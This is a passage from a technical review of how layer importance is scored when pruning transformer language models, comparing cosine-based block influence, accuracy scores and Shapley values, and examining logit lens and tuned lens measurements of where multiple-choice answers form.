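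The idea of the proof fits into three layers and vectors of three numbers. The first number is the logit for option 0, which is correct, the second is the logit for option 1, and the third has no effect on the answer. The construction has two adjustable constants, δ and M. With δ = 1 and M = 100, every token starts at (0, 1, 0), and the layers act as follows:

1. Layer 1 adds 100 to the third number, giving (0, 1, 100).
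2. Layer 2 adds 1 to the first number, giving (1, 1, 100).
3. Layer 3 adds 100 times the first number to itself and subtracts 100 from the third, giving (101, 1, 0).

Option 0 wins by 101 to 1. The large third number dominates the vector's direction, so layer 2 turns the vector by only about half a degree and has a block influence of 0.00005. Without layer 2, the first number is still 0 when it reaches layer 3, and multiplying it by 100 leaves it at 0. The final state is then (0, 1, 0), and option 1 wins.

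Removing the other layers in turn shows how the four scores differ. Output change here means the change in the probability of option 0.

| Layer removed | Final state | Block influence | Output change | Rise in loss | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (101, 1, −100) | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.00005 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 100) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |

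Layer 1 has a high block influence but doesn't contribute to the answer. Removing layer 3 leaves the options tied. If the model breaks the tie at random, its accuracy is at chance, so layer 3 gets an accuracy score of 1, the same as layer 2. The loss still distinguishes layer 3 from layer 2.

The construction needs directions in the residual stream that are irrelevant to the task and a later layer that amplifies a small change, which Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect. They expect both in real models, since much of what a model computes is irrelevant to a particular set of questions. They set the transformer's weights by hand, so the proof shows only that such a transformer can exist. Finding out how often training produces one would take experiments.

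### How well block influence predicts damage in trained models

Hinostroza and colleagues removed single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, three open models with 32 layers each, and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers, which are obviously important and would have dominated the result, leaving 280 layer-dataset pairs per model. The correlation between block influence, the cosine score, and the change in accuracy was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. It is negative because removing layers that turn the vectors more tends to reduce accuracy more. Squaring the correlations shows that block influence accounts for about 21% of the variation in the accuracy change in Pythia, 5% in Mistral and 2% in OLMo.

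They also ranked the 28 layers by each measure. A layer's two ranks matched in 6.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% expected from a random order. Exact agreement is a strict test when layers have nearly equal effects, but they consider the ranking error substantial in 53.6% of cases.

Some of this disagreement may come from noise in the measured accuracy rather than from block influence. When removing any of several layers hardly changes accuracy, noise can determine their order. But noise cannot explain the 66% average loss of accuracy from removing OLMo's layer 16. In Pythia, layers 17 to 31 all looked almost irrelevant by the cosine score, yet removing some of them did considerable damage.

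These results are compatible with the positive correlation that Men and colleagues found. Men and colleagues measured perplexity instead of accuracy, used different models and included the outer layers. Block influence can identify the outer layers as important and still be a poor guide to the middle layers, where most pruning choices occur.

### When block influence is the better choice

Block influence is much faster to compute, which matters most for large models or many repeated runs. It also doesn't need answers, which may be unavailable or hard to mark.

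Block influence is also more stable when the calibration data change. Hinostroza and colleagues pruned a quarter of Llama3-8B with different calibration sets and tested each pruned model on all eight question sets. With block influence, mean accuracy stayed near 60% whichever calibration set they used. With the accuracy score, it ranged from 56.3% to 63.2% when they calibrated on training questions from a single set, and reached 65.0% with a mix from all eight.

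With C4 web text, the accuracy score did much worse than block influence (50.2% against 59.7%). Perplexity reached 52.7%, and the output-change scores ranged from 57.6% to 59.2%. Accuracy on C4 means predicting the last token of each passage, and a layer that contributes little to this may well be necessary for answering science questions. An engineer who doesn't know what a model will be used for therefore has good reason to prefer block influence.

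For diagnosis, the same stability is partly a weakness. If different tasks need different layers, a score that hardly changes between question sets cannot show the difference. The low result on C4 is less of a problem here, because a researcher studying a fixed set of questions can calibrate on similar questions.

### How many questions the accuracy score needs

Hinostroza and colleagues computed accuracy scores for Llama3-8B with different numbers of samples from four datasets. With about 500 samples, the scores began to resemble those from 3,000, and the same layers came out as important or unimportant. Running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so using 500 takes about a sixth as long as using 3,000.

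Five hundred samples are too few to determine the exact ranking of the layers. Suppose removing a layer changes whether the model gets 30 of the 500 questions right. If each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the number of correct answers will typically shift by five or six, or about one percentage point, by chance. Layers whose real effects differ by less than this can swap places in the ranking, and iterative pruning chooses layers based on such small differences at every step. The check also used only the intact model, on datasets where accuracy meant predicting a final token. A study of multiple-choice questions should therefore repeat it with several random samples. If layers remain tied, the likelihood margin that Kim and colleagues used can separate them.

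### Averaging over many sets of layers

All the scores so far measure a layer in one particular model, which is either intact or already missing certain layers. A Shapley value, a concept from game theory, averages over many such models. If u(S) is the performance of a model that keeps only the layers in set S, the contribution of layer i to that set is

u(S with i) − u(S)

The Shapley value of layer i is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the layers to an empty model.

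In the invented example with layers A, B and C, the right option's lead was −2 without any of the three and 4 with all of them. Layer A contributes 5 if it is added before B and nothing if it is added after, so its average contribution, the Shapley value, is 2.5. Layer B's is also 2.5. Layer C always contributes 1, so it now has the lowest score and is removed next. But a layer that always added 2.5 would have the same Shapley value as A, so the value reflects A's contribution but not the fact that B can replace it.

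Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for a large model, since 32 layers have about 4.3 billion subsets. Ding and colleagues instead measure perplexity on ten book excerpts for a random sample of subsets, with equal numbers at each size. They train a small neural network on the results to predict how other subsets would perform, and estimate the Shapley values from its predictions. With nine layers removed from Llama3-8B, their method gave a perplexity of 45 on Wikipedia text, compared with 64 for SLEB. With twelve removed, SLEB did better on that text, at 127 against 305, but worse on two other collections.

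Ding and colleagues also give an example of iterative pruning missing the best pair. Layer 27 did the least damage when removed alone, and layer 10 was the best second choice, giving a perplexity of 15.4535 with both removed. Removing layers 10 and 11 instead gave 15.4279, which is only about 0.03 lower and hardly matters in practice.

Other approximations stay closer to the intact model, because a model with most of its layers missing hardly works, and contributions measured in it reveal little about the original. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) samples only nearby layers and removes at most four, which overestimates the values but, according to the paper, preserves their order. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a sliding window of neighbours around each layer. These methods miss dependencies between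 distant layers, which may include the amplification in OLMo.

### What follows when block influence sets the order

Shi and colleagues choose each layer to remove by block influence, then test whether the model still answers correctly. If it does, how they chose the layers does not matter. A collapse is harder to interpret, because block influence may have selected a layer like OLMo's layer 16 while harmless layers were still available. The number of layers removed before the collapse is therefore only a lower limit on how many the model could lose.

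The order in which block influence removes layers is weak evidence of how much the answers depend on them. It would tend to remove later layers first anyway, because the vectors there are longer. Showing that the answers depend less on those layers requires measuring accuracy after each removal.

Removing single layers from Llama3-8B provides a partial check on block influence. Shi and colleagues measured an ARC-Challenge accuracy of 82.8% without layer 16, 72.3% without layer 17, 81.7% without layer 18 and 82.7% without layer 19. Pruning by block influence kept layer 17, whose removal did the most damage of the four, throughout the first seven removals. But it removed layer 18 and kept layer 16, although removing layer 16 from the intact model did slightly less damage. The difference is small and could change once other layers are missing, but it raises the question of whether another order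 would have postponed the collapse.

A researcher can investigate the cause of a collapse without running the whole search again. If a 32-layer model collapses at the eighth removal, the researcher can go back to the 25-layer version and try removing each layer in turn, which takes 25 tests with the accuracy score. If accuracy holds up after one of these removals, the choice of the eighth layer caused the collapse, and the search can continue from there. If every removal causes a collapse, the choice of the eighth layer did not cause it, although a different set of seven earlier removals might have allowed further removals.

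## Choosing the questions and the way answers are marked

How much removing a layer changes a model's accuracy depends on the questions used to test it. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed layer 14 from OLMo, accuracy fell by about 41% on MathInstruct but by only about 1% on CodeAlpaca. Removing layer 23 from Mistral-7B improved the MathInstruct score but worsened the CodeAlpaca score by about 6%. A researcher can therefore judge whether a model needs a layer only after fixing the task, the data and the rule for marking answers.

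Block influence shows little of this variation. *What Matters in Transformers* used maps of cosine scores to argue that mostly the same layers are unimportant for every task. Hinostroza and colleagues put block influence and the accuracy score on a common scale and found that, in OLMo, the accuracy score varied significantly more across ten datasets. Some of the extra variation must be noise, since accuracy shifts by chance with the sample of questions, but noise is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for layer 14.

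### Large cuts and the location of knowledge

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed layers to study where a model stores knowledge. They reasoned that if a model still answers factual questions correctly without a layer, it doesn't need that layer's weights to store the facts.

They removed one contiguous block of layers at a time. Every gap gives the next remaining layer an unfamiliar input, and a single block leaves only one gap. To choose a block of n layers, they compared the state x_l entering layer l with the state x_(l+n) entering layer l+n, at the last token of each text:

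d = (1/π) × arccos[ x_l · x_(l+n) / (‖x_l‖ ‖x_(l+n)‖) ]

This angular distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. They averaged it over many texts and removed the block with the smallest value. They then briefly fine-tuned most of the pruned models to recover lost performance, a step called "healing". Healing used 164 or 328 million tokens of C4 web text and trained only small matrices added to the feed-forward parts.

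In seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as the block of removed layers grew, then dropped sharply to 25%, the level expected from guessing. The drop came after about 45–55% of the layers were removed in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. BoolQ followed a similar pattern. Healing delayed the drop slightly but did not prevent it.

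Without healing, the loss on web text jumped at about the same point where question answering failed. With healing, it rose slowly and steadily through that point, and in Llama-2-70B it kept doing so until at least 80% of the layers were gone. A healed model could therefore be guessing on MMLU while predicting web text almost as well as a slightly deeper model that could still answer the questions. Gromov and colleagues leave open why healing smooths the loss but not the accuracy.

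They also tried removing the deepest layers, except the last, without measuring any distances. This quickly ruined the models, but after healing they did nearly as well as models whose blocks had been chosen by distance. They conclude that fine-tuning repairs the join and does not teach the model new knowledge. Because the two methods end up so close, healed models are poor evidence about particular layers. Hinostroza and colleagues likewise found that, after fine-tuning, a model missing a random quarter of its layers did about as well as one missing a carefully chosen quarter.

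Gromov and colleagues suggest that the flat stretch means either that training makes poor use of the deeper layers or that the shallow layers play a critical role in storing knowledge. The flat stretch shows that the remaining layers are enough for MMLU, but not that the removed layers held no knowledge, because they may have held a second copy. The drop doesn't locate the knowledge either, because a model that still has the facts may have lost the ability to turn them into an answer.

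To find out which tasks do need the deeper layers, they compared two hypotheses on Llama-2-70B. The deeper layers might be needed for complicated computations such as reasoning, or whenever a model has to write many tokens before answering. Accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as they removed layers. Accuracy on MMLU stayed flat even when the model had to write out its reasoning first, so they favoured the first hypothesis.

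MMLU is a weaker test of generated reasoning than GSM8K. The intact model scored about 69% on MMLU when it answered directly and about 43% when it reasoned first, so the written reasoning wasn't helping. A pruned model could have reasoned worse without its score dropping much. GSM8K gives no options to choose from, so the model has to work out the answer.

### The same tasks with an accuracy score

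Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the task comparison on Llama3-8B. With the cosine method of Gromov and colleagues, they saw the same pattern, with MMLU accuracy holding up at first while HellaSwag and especially GSM8K accuracy fell early. They then removed layers one at a time, choosing each by accuracy on the task's own training questions. With this method, HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% with seven layers (22%) removed, and GSM8K accuracy fell only slightly with two removed.

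The early damage that Gromov and colleagues saw was therefore at least partly due to which layers they removed. Reasoning tasks don't need every layer, but they may need more layers than factual questions do, since accuracy on GSM8K fell after far fewer removals than accuracy on MMLU under either method.

The re-run changed both the score and the procedure, and the change of score may explain only a small part of the result on HellaSwag. When eight layers were removed iteratively, choosing them by the accuracy score gave a HellaSwag result only two points higher than choosing them by block influence. Hinostroza and colleagues also compared the two procedures and report that some trends became less pronounced, but they stand by their conclusion.

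### Scoring layers on web text or on questions

The two calibrations that Kim and colleagues used in their search comparison also led to different layers. With perplexity on C4, the selected layers were mostly neighbours in the middle and later parts of the model. With the likelihood margin on common-sense questions, they were scattered over more of the depth.

The resulting models could differ greatly in how well they predict text and still answer about the same number of questions correctly. The table shows Qwen3-8B with seven layers removed. Perplexity is the mean over three text collections, and accuracy is the mean over six question sets.

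| Calibration and procedure | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| Web text, together | 25.4 | 58.9% |
| Questions, together | 7,165 | 55.4% |
| Web text, one at a time | 23.1 | 61.1% |
| Questions, one at a time | 994 | 61.0% |

The two models in the last rows are equally accurate, although one has 43 times the perplexity of the other. A model with a perplexity of 994 probably can't write usable prose, so the layers that are enough to answer these questions are not enough for writing. Calibrating on questions did not always produce better answers. With one-shot pruning, the model calibrated on questions scored 3.5 points lower than the one calibrated on web text.

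Perplexity still gave some indication of accuracy when the damage was severe. Among models pruned with the likelihood margin, those with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. Among models pruned with perplexity, whose perplexities were much closer together, the relation was weakly reversed (−0.27). Each correlation is based on only seven search methods, some of which chose identical layers.

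Kim and colleagues changed the score and the texts together, so their results can't show which altered the choice of layers. Results from Hinostroza and colleagues suggest that both affect how well the pruned model answers. They removed one set of eight layers from Llama3-8B for all their benchmarks. When they calibrated on a mix of questions, mean accuracy was 65.0% with the accuracy score and 47.1% with the perplexity score. When they used the accuracy score but calibrated on C4, mean accuracy was 50.2%.

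### Choosing layers on one benchmark and testing on another

Layers that can be removed without much harm for one set of questions can often, but not always, be removed for others too. The next table gives the accuracy (in percent) of Llama3-8B after Hinostroza and colleagues removed eight layers one at a time, using the accuracy score to choose each layer. The columns show which data they used to make these choices.

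| Test questions | Own training questions | ARC-Easy | Mix of all eight | C4 web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 49.6 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 36.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.0 | 75.0 | 71.7 | 56.5 |
| BoolQ | 84.0 | 66.9 | 78.4 | 53.4 |
| HellaSwag | 71.5 | 73.6 | 73.4 | 60.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.8 | 33.8 |
| PIQA | 79.1 | 78.5 | 76.6 | 72.6 |
| WinoGrande | 73.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 60.1 |
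| MMLU | 63.0 | 44.8 | 58.0 | 28.5 |

Layers chosen on ARC-Easy, a set of easier school science questions, worked about as well for five other sets as layers chosen on those sets' own questions. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag they worked slightly better, presumably by chance or because the greedy search had missed a better choice of layers. But accuracy was 17 points lower on BoolQ and 18 points lower on MMLU. Accuracy on both recovered much of the loss when the calibration mix included some of their training questions.

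Hinostroza and colleagues don't know why ARC-Easy transfers so well. The form of the answer might explain the exceptions. In the default settings of the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, a model answers MMLU with a letter and BoolQ with yes or no. In the other six sets, it chooses between phrases or sentences. If Hinostroza and colleagues used these settings, calibrating on ARC-Easy never tested whether the model could still turn its choice into a label. Calibrating on ARC-Easy with lettered options would test this explanation. If the pruned model then kept its accuracy on MMLU, the cause would be the form of the answer rather than the knowledge involved.

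### Three ways to mark an answer

With letter marking, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the test compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. The model has to choose an option and match it to its letter. The result depends only on the probabilities of these letters for a single token, so damage to the model's predictions for the rest of the vocabulary does not affect it.

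With full-text marking, the prompt usually contains only the question. The test computes the probability of each option's text and picks the most probable one. Long options are at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below 1. Suppose one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.2 each and another has six with a probability of 0.5 each. Their probabilities are 0.04 and about 0.016, so the first option wins, but the second wins if the test averages the log-probabilities per token. Removing a layer could change the answer under one of these rules but not the other.

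With free generation, the model writes a response and a program extracts the final answer. The model can't guess from a list of options, and an early mistake can make the rest of the response wrong. If each of 100 tokens had an independent 1% chance of an error that ruined the answer, only about 37% of answers would be correct. The program can also reject a correct answer because it is in the wrong format.

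The marking rule could also explain the contrast that Gromov and colleagues found between MMLU and HellaSwag. They marked MMLU by letter, while the standard HellaSwag test that they used compares the full text of four endings. Full-text marking adds up the same token losses that determine perplexity, so HellaSwag accuracy might fall along with text prediction whether or not the questions involve reasoning. Marking each set of questions both ways would separate the two explanations.

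Results from different studies suggest that the marking rule strongly affects scores. For the intact Llama 3.1 8B, Kim and colleagues report 54.9% on ARC-Challenge with the LM Evaluation Harness. In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and Asher (2025) asked the instruction-tuned version to reply with only a letter, and it scored 75.9%, though its extra training may account for some of the gap. Shi and colleagues, whose method gives each option a single logit, measured 51% on HellaSwag with two layers removed from Llama3-8B, while Hinostroza and colleagues measured 71.5% with eight removed. Marking may help explain this difference too, but the two studies removed different layers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

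### Removals that raise accuracy

Naim and colleagues used iterative pruning to improve models. Their method, TALE, scores layers by validation accuracy and stops when every further removal would lower accuracy below that of the original model. They tested five models on nine benchmarks without retraining, and in every case some pruned version beat the original.

Small differences between tasks changed which removals helped. Removing layer 3 of Llama 3.1 8B improved accuracy on GSM8K-Hard, a selection of GSM8K problems with more than five premises, but reduced it on MATH500, another set of maths problems. Removing layer 11 did the reverse, so even "mathematics" is too broad a description of the task. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions, removing layer 25 alone lowered accuracy by about 50 points.

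Naim and colleagues think some layers degrade the information a task needs. They trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from the state after each layer, and the answer was sometimes harder to read after a layer than before it. Removing the first layer that TALE selected made the answer easier to read in later layers.

A comparison of prompts suggests another cause for some of the gains. The table shows percent accuracy for prompts with no worked examples and for prompts with five or eight. Lucie is a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training in French conversation. The BIG-Bench questions ask whether a logical expression is true or false.

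| Model and questions | Intact, no examples | Best pruned, no examples | Intact, with examples | Best pruned, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K-Hard | 15.1 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 20.5 | 26.0 | 44.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BIG-Bench | 75.2 | 83.6 | 70.0 | 83.6 |
| Lucie 7B, BoolQ | 53.7 | 77.5 | 77.6 | 79.1 |
| Lucie 7B, MMLU | 21.4 | 43.0 | 41.0 | 43.4 |

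On GSM8K-Hard, pruning more than doubled Llama's accuracy when the prompt had no examples, but the intact model scored much higher with eight examples, and pruning did not improve that score. For Lucie, adding five examples raised accuracy about as much as removing five layers on BoolQ or eight on MMLU. In these cases the removed layers may have interfered with following the instructions or the required format, which for GSM8K was a number after four hash signs. This can't be the whole explanation, because pruning still improved accuracy on MATH500 and BIG-Bench when the prompt included examples.

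The prompt also changed how many layers seemed removable, even with the same model, problems and search method. With no examples in the prompt, Naim and colleagues removed six layers from Llama 3.1 8B before its GSM8K-Hard accuracy fell below the intact model's 15.1%. With eight examples, they couldn't remove any layers without accuracy falling below the intact model's 60.7%.

Some of the smaller gains may be luck. Most of the percentages for GSM8K-Hard are multiples of 1/89, which suggests the test had only 89 problems. Lucie's improvement with examples, from 27.0% to 29.2%, would then mean two more correct answers. The jump from 15.1% to 37.1% is too large to be luck.

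### Pruning models that write their answers

Two models with similar scores on multiple-choice questions can differ greatly in how well they write solutions. In *SliMOO*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-70B with the ShortGPT method, which ranks layers by block influence. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell only from 78.5% to 77.8%, but it fell from 80.8% to 12.7% on GSM8K and from 51.8% to 18.3% on HumanEval, where the model writes short programs.

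Their own method, SliMOO, searches for a better set of layers by trial and recombination. It measures how much the pruned model's next-token probabilities differ from the intact model's on texts from four areas, and looks for sets that keep the difference small in all four. They also ran searches using only one area. Each search in the table removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-70B. The figures are average scores in percent. The maths and code tests require written answers, and the knowledge and common-sense tests are multiple choice.

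| Removal guided by | Maths | Code | Knowledge and common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 52.5 | 58.3 | 72.3 |
| Block influence (ShortGPT) | 12.9 | 15.5 | 65.9 |
| General text | 24.3 | 35.0 | 64.6 |
| Maths | 36.1 | 34.9 | 66.4 |
| Code | 30.9 | 38.6 | 65.7 |
| Knowledge | 25.5 | 27.2 | 67.5 |
| All four areas (SliMOO) | 34.4 | 39.1 | 66.9 |

The pruned models differ by less than three points in the last column but by up to 23 points in maths. Someone who tested them only on multiple-choice questions might think it made little difference which set of layers was removed. The choice of layers explains much of the damage to maths and code, as it did in the re-run of Gromov and colleagues' experiment, but not all of it. Even the model pruned by the search guided by maths lost 31% of the intact model's maths score. The model pruned by the search guided by knowledge lost only about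 12% of the intact model's above-chance accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

Model size also seems to matter. Llama-3.1-405B's maths score fell from 60.4% to 49.8% when SliMOO removed a quarter of its layers, a smaller relative loss than the 70-billion-parameter model's.

The balance of the calibration data had effects that are hard to explain. When Li and colleagues gave half of the calibration text to code and divided the rest equally, the maths score fell from 34.4% to 18.3%. A shortage of maths text can't be the reason, because the search still had about 44,000 tokens of it, and cutting every area to about 33,000 tokens had produced exactly the same pruned model as the full amount. The search may vary a good deal from run to run, in which case a single set of removed layers is weak evidence about which layers maths requires.

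### Setting up the questions for a diagnostic study

A diagnostic study needs an intact model that scores well above chance. Without examples, Lucie scored 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing, and Naim and colleagues could remove 22 of its 32 layers without its score falling any lower. This doesn't mean that ten layers are enough for MMLU. The researcher should find a better prompt before pruning, then use the same prompt and marking rule both to choose layers and to test the result.

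Marking every pruned model's answers in a second way takes little compute compared with the search. If accuracy falls to chance when the model answers with letters but holds when it is scored on the full answer texts, the model has probably lost the link between options and letters but kept the ability to recognise the answer. For generated answers, the researcher can count responses with no readable final answer separately from wrong ones. If removing a layer mainly increases the unreadable responses, it may have damaged the format and left the calculation intact. The researcher can check this by reading the model's working.

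## Measuring at which layer the answer appears

To find the depth at which the answer forms, Shi and colleagues read a provisional answer from the model after every layer, first with all layers in place and then again as they removed layers. They needed these readings because accuracy after each removal shows only when a model starts to fail. From the readings, they measured how far the right option leads and how often the model picks each option.

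### Reading an unfinished answer with the logit lens

A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 to read predictions from the middle of GPT-2. The method applies the conversion from state to logits, which normally follows the last layer, after earlier layers too. For a question with lettered options, it takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the question and save the last token's vector after every layer. The model predicts the letter from this position.
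2. Pass each saved vector through the model's final normalisation.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix to get the logits.
4. Keep the logits of the option letters and ignore the rest.

If h_l is the state after layer l and W is the output matrix, steps 2 and 3 are

z_l = W · Norm(h_l)

Llama and Qwen models normalise by dividing a vector by the root mean square of its numbers and then multiplying each number by a learned constant. After the division, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become about (0.85, 1.13). Without the division, the longer vectors of later layers would produce larger logits, and the right option's margin would seem to grow with depth even if the vector's direction stayed the same. The division equalises the lengths, but two layers can still represent the same information in different directions, so their margins may not be directly comparable, although Shi and colleagues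 say they are.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's output as W · Norm(h_l + the updates of all later layers). The logit lens sets those later updates to zero, so its reading after layer 18 of a 32-layer model is exactly what the model would output with its last 14 layers removed.

### Decision margin

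The decision margin is the right option's logit minus the highest wrong option's logit, averaged over N questions:

DM(l) = (1/N) × sum over i of [ z_(i,c) − max over j ≠ c of z_(i,j) ]

Here c is the correct option for question i, j runs over the other options, and all logits come from the lens after layer l. The transition point is the layer at which the margin changes from negative to positive and stays positive.

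Shi and colleagues describe the margin as a "probability gap", but their formula subtracts logits. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A margin of 0.7 means the right option is about twice as probable as the most probable wrong option, whether the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2 or 0.0004 and 0.0002. The probability gap would be 0.2 in the first case and 0.0002 in the second.

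The sign of the average margin doesn't show whether the model answers most questions correctly. If three questions have margins of +0.7, −1.2 and +0.2, the mean is −0.1, although the model answers two of the three correctly. Margins of +3, −1 and −1 have a positive mean, although only one answer is right. Averaging probability gaps instead of margins can also change the sign. With two options, margins of +2, +2 and −5 average −0.33, but the corresponding probability gaps average +0.18.

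With more than two options, a model that guesses has a negative margin on average, because the right option's logit is compared with the highest of several wrong ones. If the four logits are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the right option has the highest logit a quarter of the time, but its logit is on average 0.85 below the highest wrong one. A model can therefore do much better than chance before its average margin reaches zero. Shi and colleagues describe the layers with a negative margin as unable to predict the correct answer yet, which is a stronger claim than the measurement supports. Accuracy at each layer, computed from the same logits, would show how many questions the model already gets right.

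### Option frequency

The second measurement, option frequency, is the share of questions on which option j has the highest logit after layer l:

OF(l, j) = (1/N) × (number of questions for which the lens picks j)

Shi and colleagues compare these shares with how often each option is correct, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. If the four letters are correct equally often and the model always picks A, the divergence of its choices from the distribution of correct answers is ln 4, or about 1.39.

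Option frequency can reveal a bias towards one letter but not whether the answers are correct. A model that answered B whenever A was right, C whenever B was right, and so on would have balanced frequencies and an accuracy of zero. The margin, however, does not distinguish a model that always picks A from one whose wrong answers are spread evenly.

### Transition points in unpruned models

Shi and colleagues found that in the intact models, the margin stayed negative through the early layers and then abruptly crossed zero at layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. They call the layers before this transition point the Silent Phase and those after it the Decisive Phase. The Decisive Phase takes up roughly 40% of the depth in the two Llama models but about 17% in Qwen3-4B.

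The distribution of chosen options changed before the margin turned positive. On ARC-Challenge, Llama3-8B mostly chose one option in layers 1 to 13, whatever the question. Between layers 13 and 18, its choices spread to the other options. After the transition, how often it chose each option closely matched how often that option was correct. Shi and colleagues conclude that the Silent Phase is necessary preparation, even though the answers read from its layers are mostly wrong.

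Llama2-7B had no transition point on HellaSwag, where it was no better than guessing even before pruning. Its margin was negative at every layer.

Shi and colleagues also added random noise, scaled to each layer's variation, to the states of the intact models. In the Silent Phase, even noise with a relative variance of 0.02 lowered the margin considerably, while in Qwen3-4B's Decisive Phase the margin stayed stable at a noise variance of 0.1. They take this as evidence that the early phase is fragile. However, noise added early passes through more layers, which can amplify it, so some difference would be likely even in a model without two phases.

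### The same models under another definition

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) applied the logit lens to four intact, instruction-tuned models in *The Hard Decision Layer*. They ranked the four option letters at each layer and tracked the letter that the model finally chose, whether or not it was right. They defined the hard decision layer as the one where this letter's average rank improves most. The table shows their results on 100 CommonsenseQA questions.

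| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

The sharp change is therefore not limited to Shi and colleagues' margin. It occurred at the same layer on all four question sets for Qwen and Mistral, and on three of four for Llama and Granite. The layer also stayed the same in seven of eight cases when Qwen and Llama were fine-tuned, and when the number of options was changed to three or five. However, Mistral's 45% is well above chance, so the change is not always from guessing to answering.

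For Qwen3-4B, the two definitions give layers 25 and 30. The definitions can give different layers because the chosen letter can rise sharply in rank while the right option's average margin is still negative. But Qwen already answered 87% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly after the jump, so the margin on those questions is unlikely to have stayed negative for five more layers. The studies also used different questions and perhaps different prompts and versions of the model. A transition point should therefore be reported with its prompt and question set, not as a fixed property of the model.

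Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that engineers could remove the layers after the hard decision layer, which would cut Llama's depth by up to 44%. A lens reading at a given layer is the output of the model cut off at that layer, so their figures show that Llama would lose at least 17 points on CommonsenseQA, while Qwen would lose almost nothing. They also warn that the final layers may be essential when the prompt's format changes.

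### Whether the lens can read the middle layers

If the margin turns positive at layer 18, the model may compute the answer there, or the answer may already have been present in a form that the output matrix can't decode. In the three-layer construction that Hinostroza and colleagues used against block influence, the right option trails by 1 after layer 1, ties after layer 2 and leads by 100 after layer 3. The transition point is layer 3, even though that layer only amplifies the small signal that layer 2 added.

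Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for several models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured some tokens so strongly that its average prediction differed from the model's final one by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits. Shi and colleagues say that applying the final normalisation makes the readings less poorly calibrated, but Belrose and colleagues had already applied it.

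Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a matrix A_l and a vector b_l for each layer:

TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

A tuned reading applies a simple map to a layer's state. The map is trained to match the model's own final prediction, without using the correct answers, and it compensates for changes in how successive layers represent information. Getting the final answer from an early layer this way shows that a simple map can predict the answer from that layer's state, but not that the model has already settled on it.

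How much the correction matters seems to depend on the model and the task. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that it raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 5–8% to 30–36% and made one computation visible six layers earlier. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports an increase from 10.8% to 19.0% at layer 6 (counting from 0) of a 12-layer model, but the rise with depth kept its shape. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports little change on BoolQ in an exploratory test with 100 prompts and one random seed.

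The two lenses can agree and still both miss an answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), they agreed on at least 99.2% of the reasoning steps tested. But at mid-depth, the logit lens agreed on only 75.6% of steps with Patchscopes, a method that copies a state into another prompt and has the model generate text from it. In almost all the disagreements, Patchscopes detected an answer that the logit lens did not.

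Results on multiple-choice questions suggest that the late choice is not just a defect of the untuned lens. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four models, including Llama3-8B. The valid options became the highest-ranked tokens in the first half of the layers, and the choice between them came later. On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B's readings favoured option A in the middle layers, similar to the one-option bias that Shi and colleagues found.

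Gupta and colleagues checked the two stages without a lens. They took the state at the answer position while the model judged whether a text was positive or negative, and copied it into the same layer while the model answered an MMLU question. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but at a later layer it answered "positive" or "negative". The later state evidently already encoded which kind of answer to give, although this test doesn't show at which layer the model chose between A, B, C and D.

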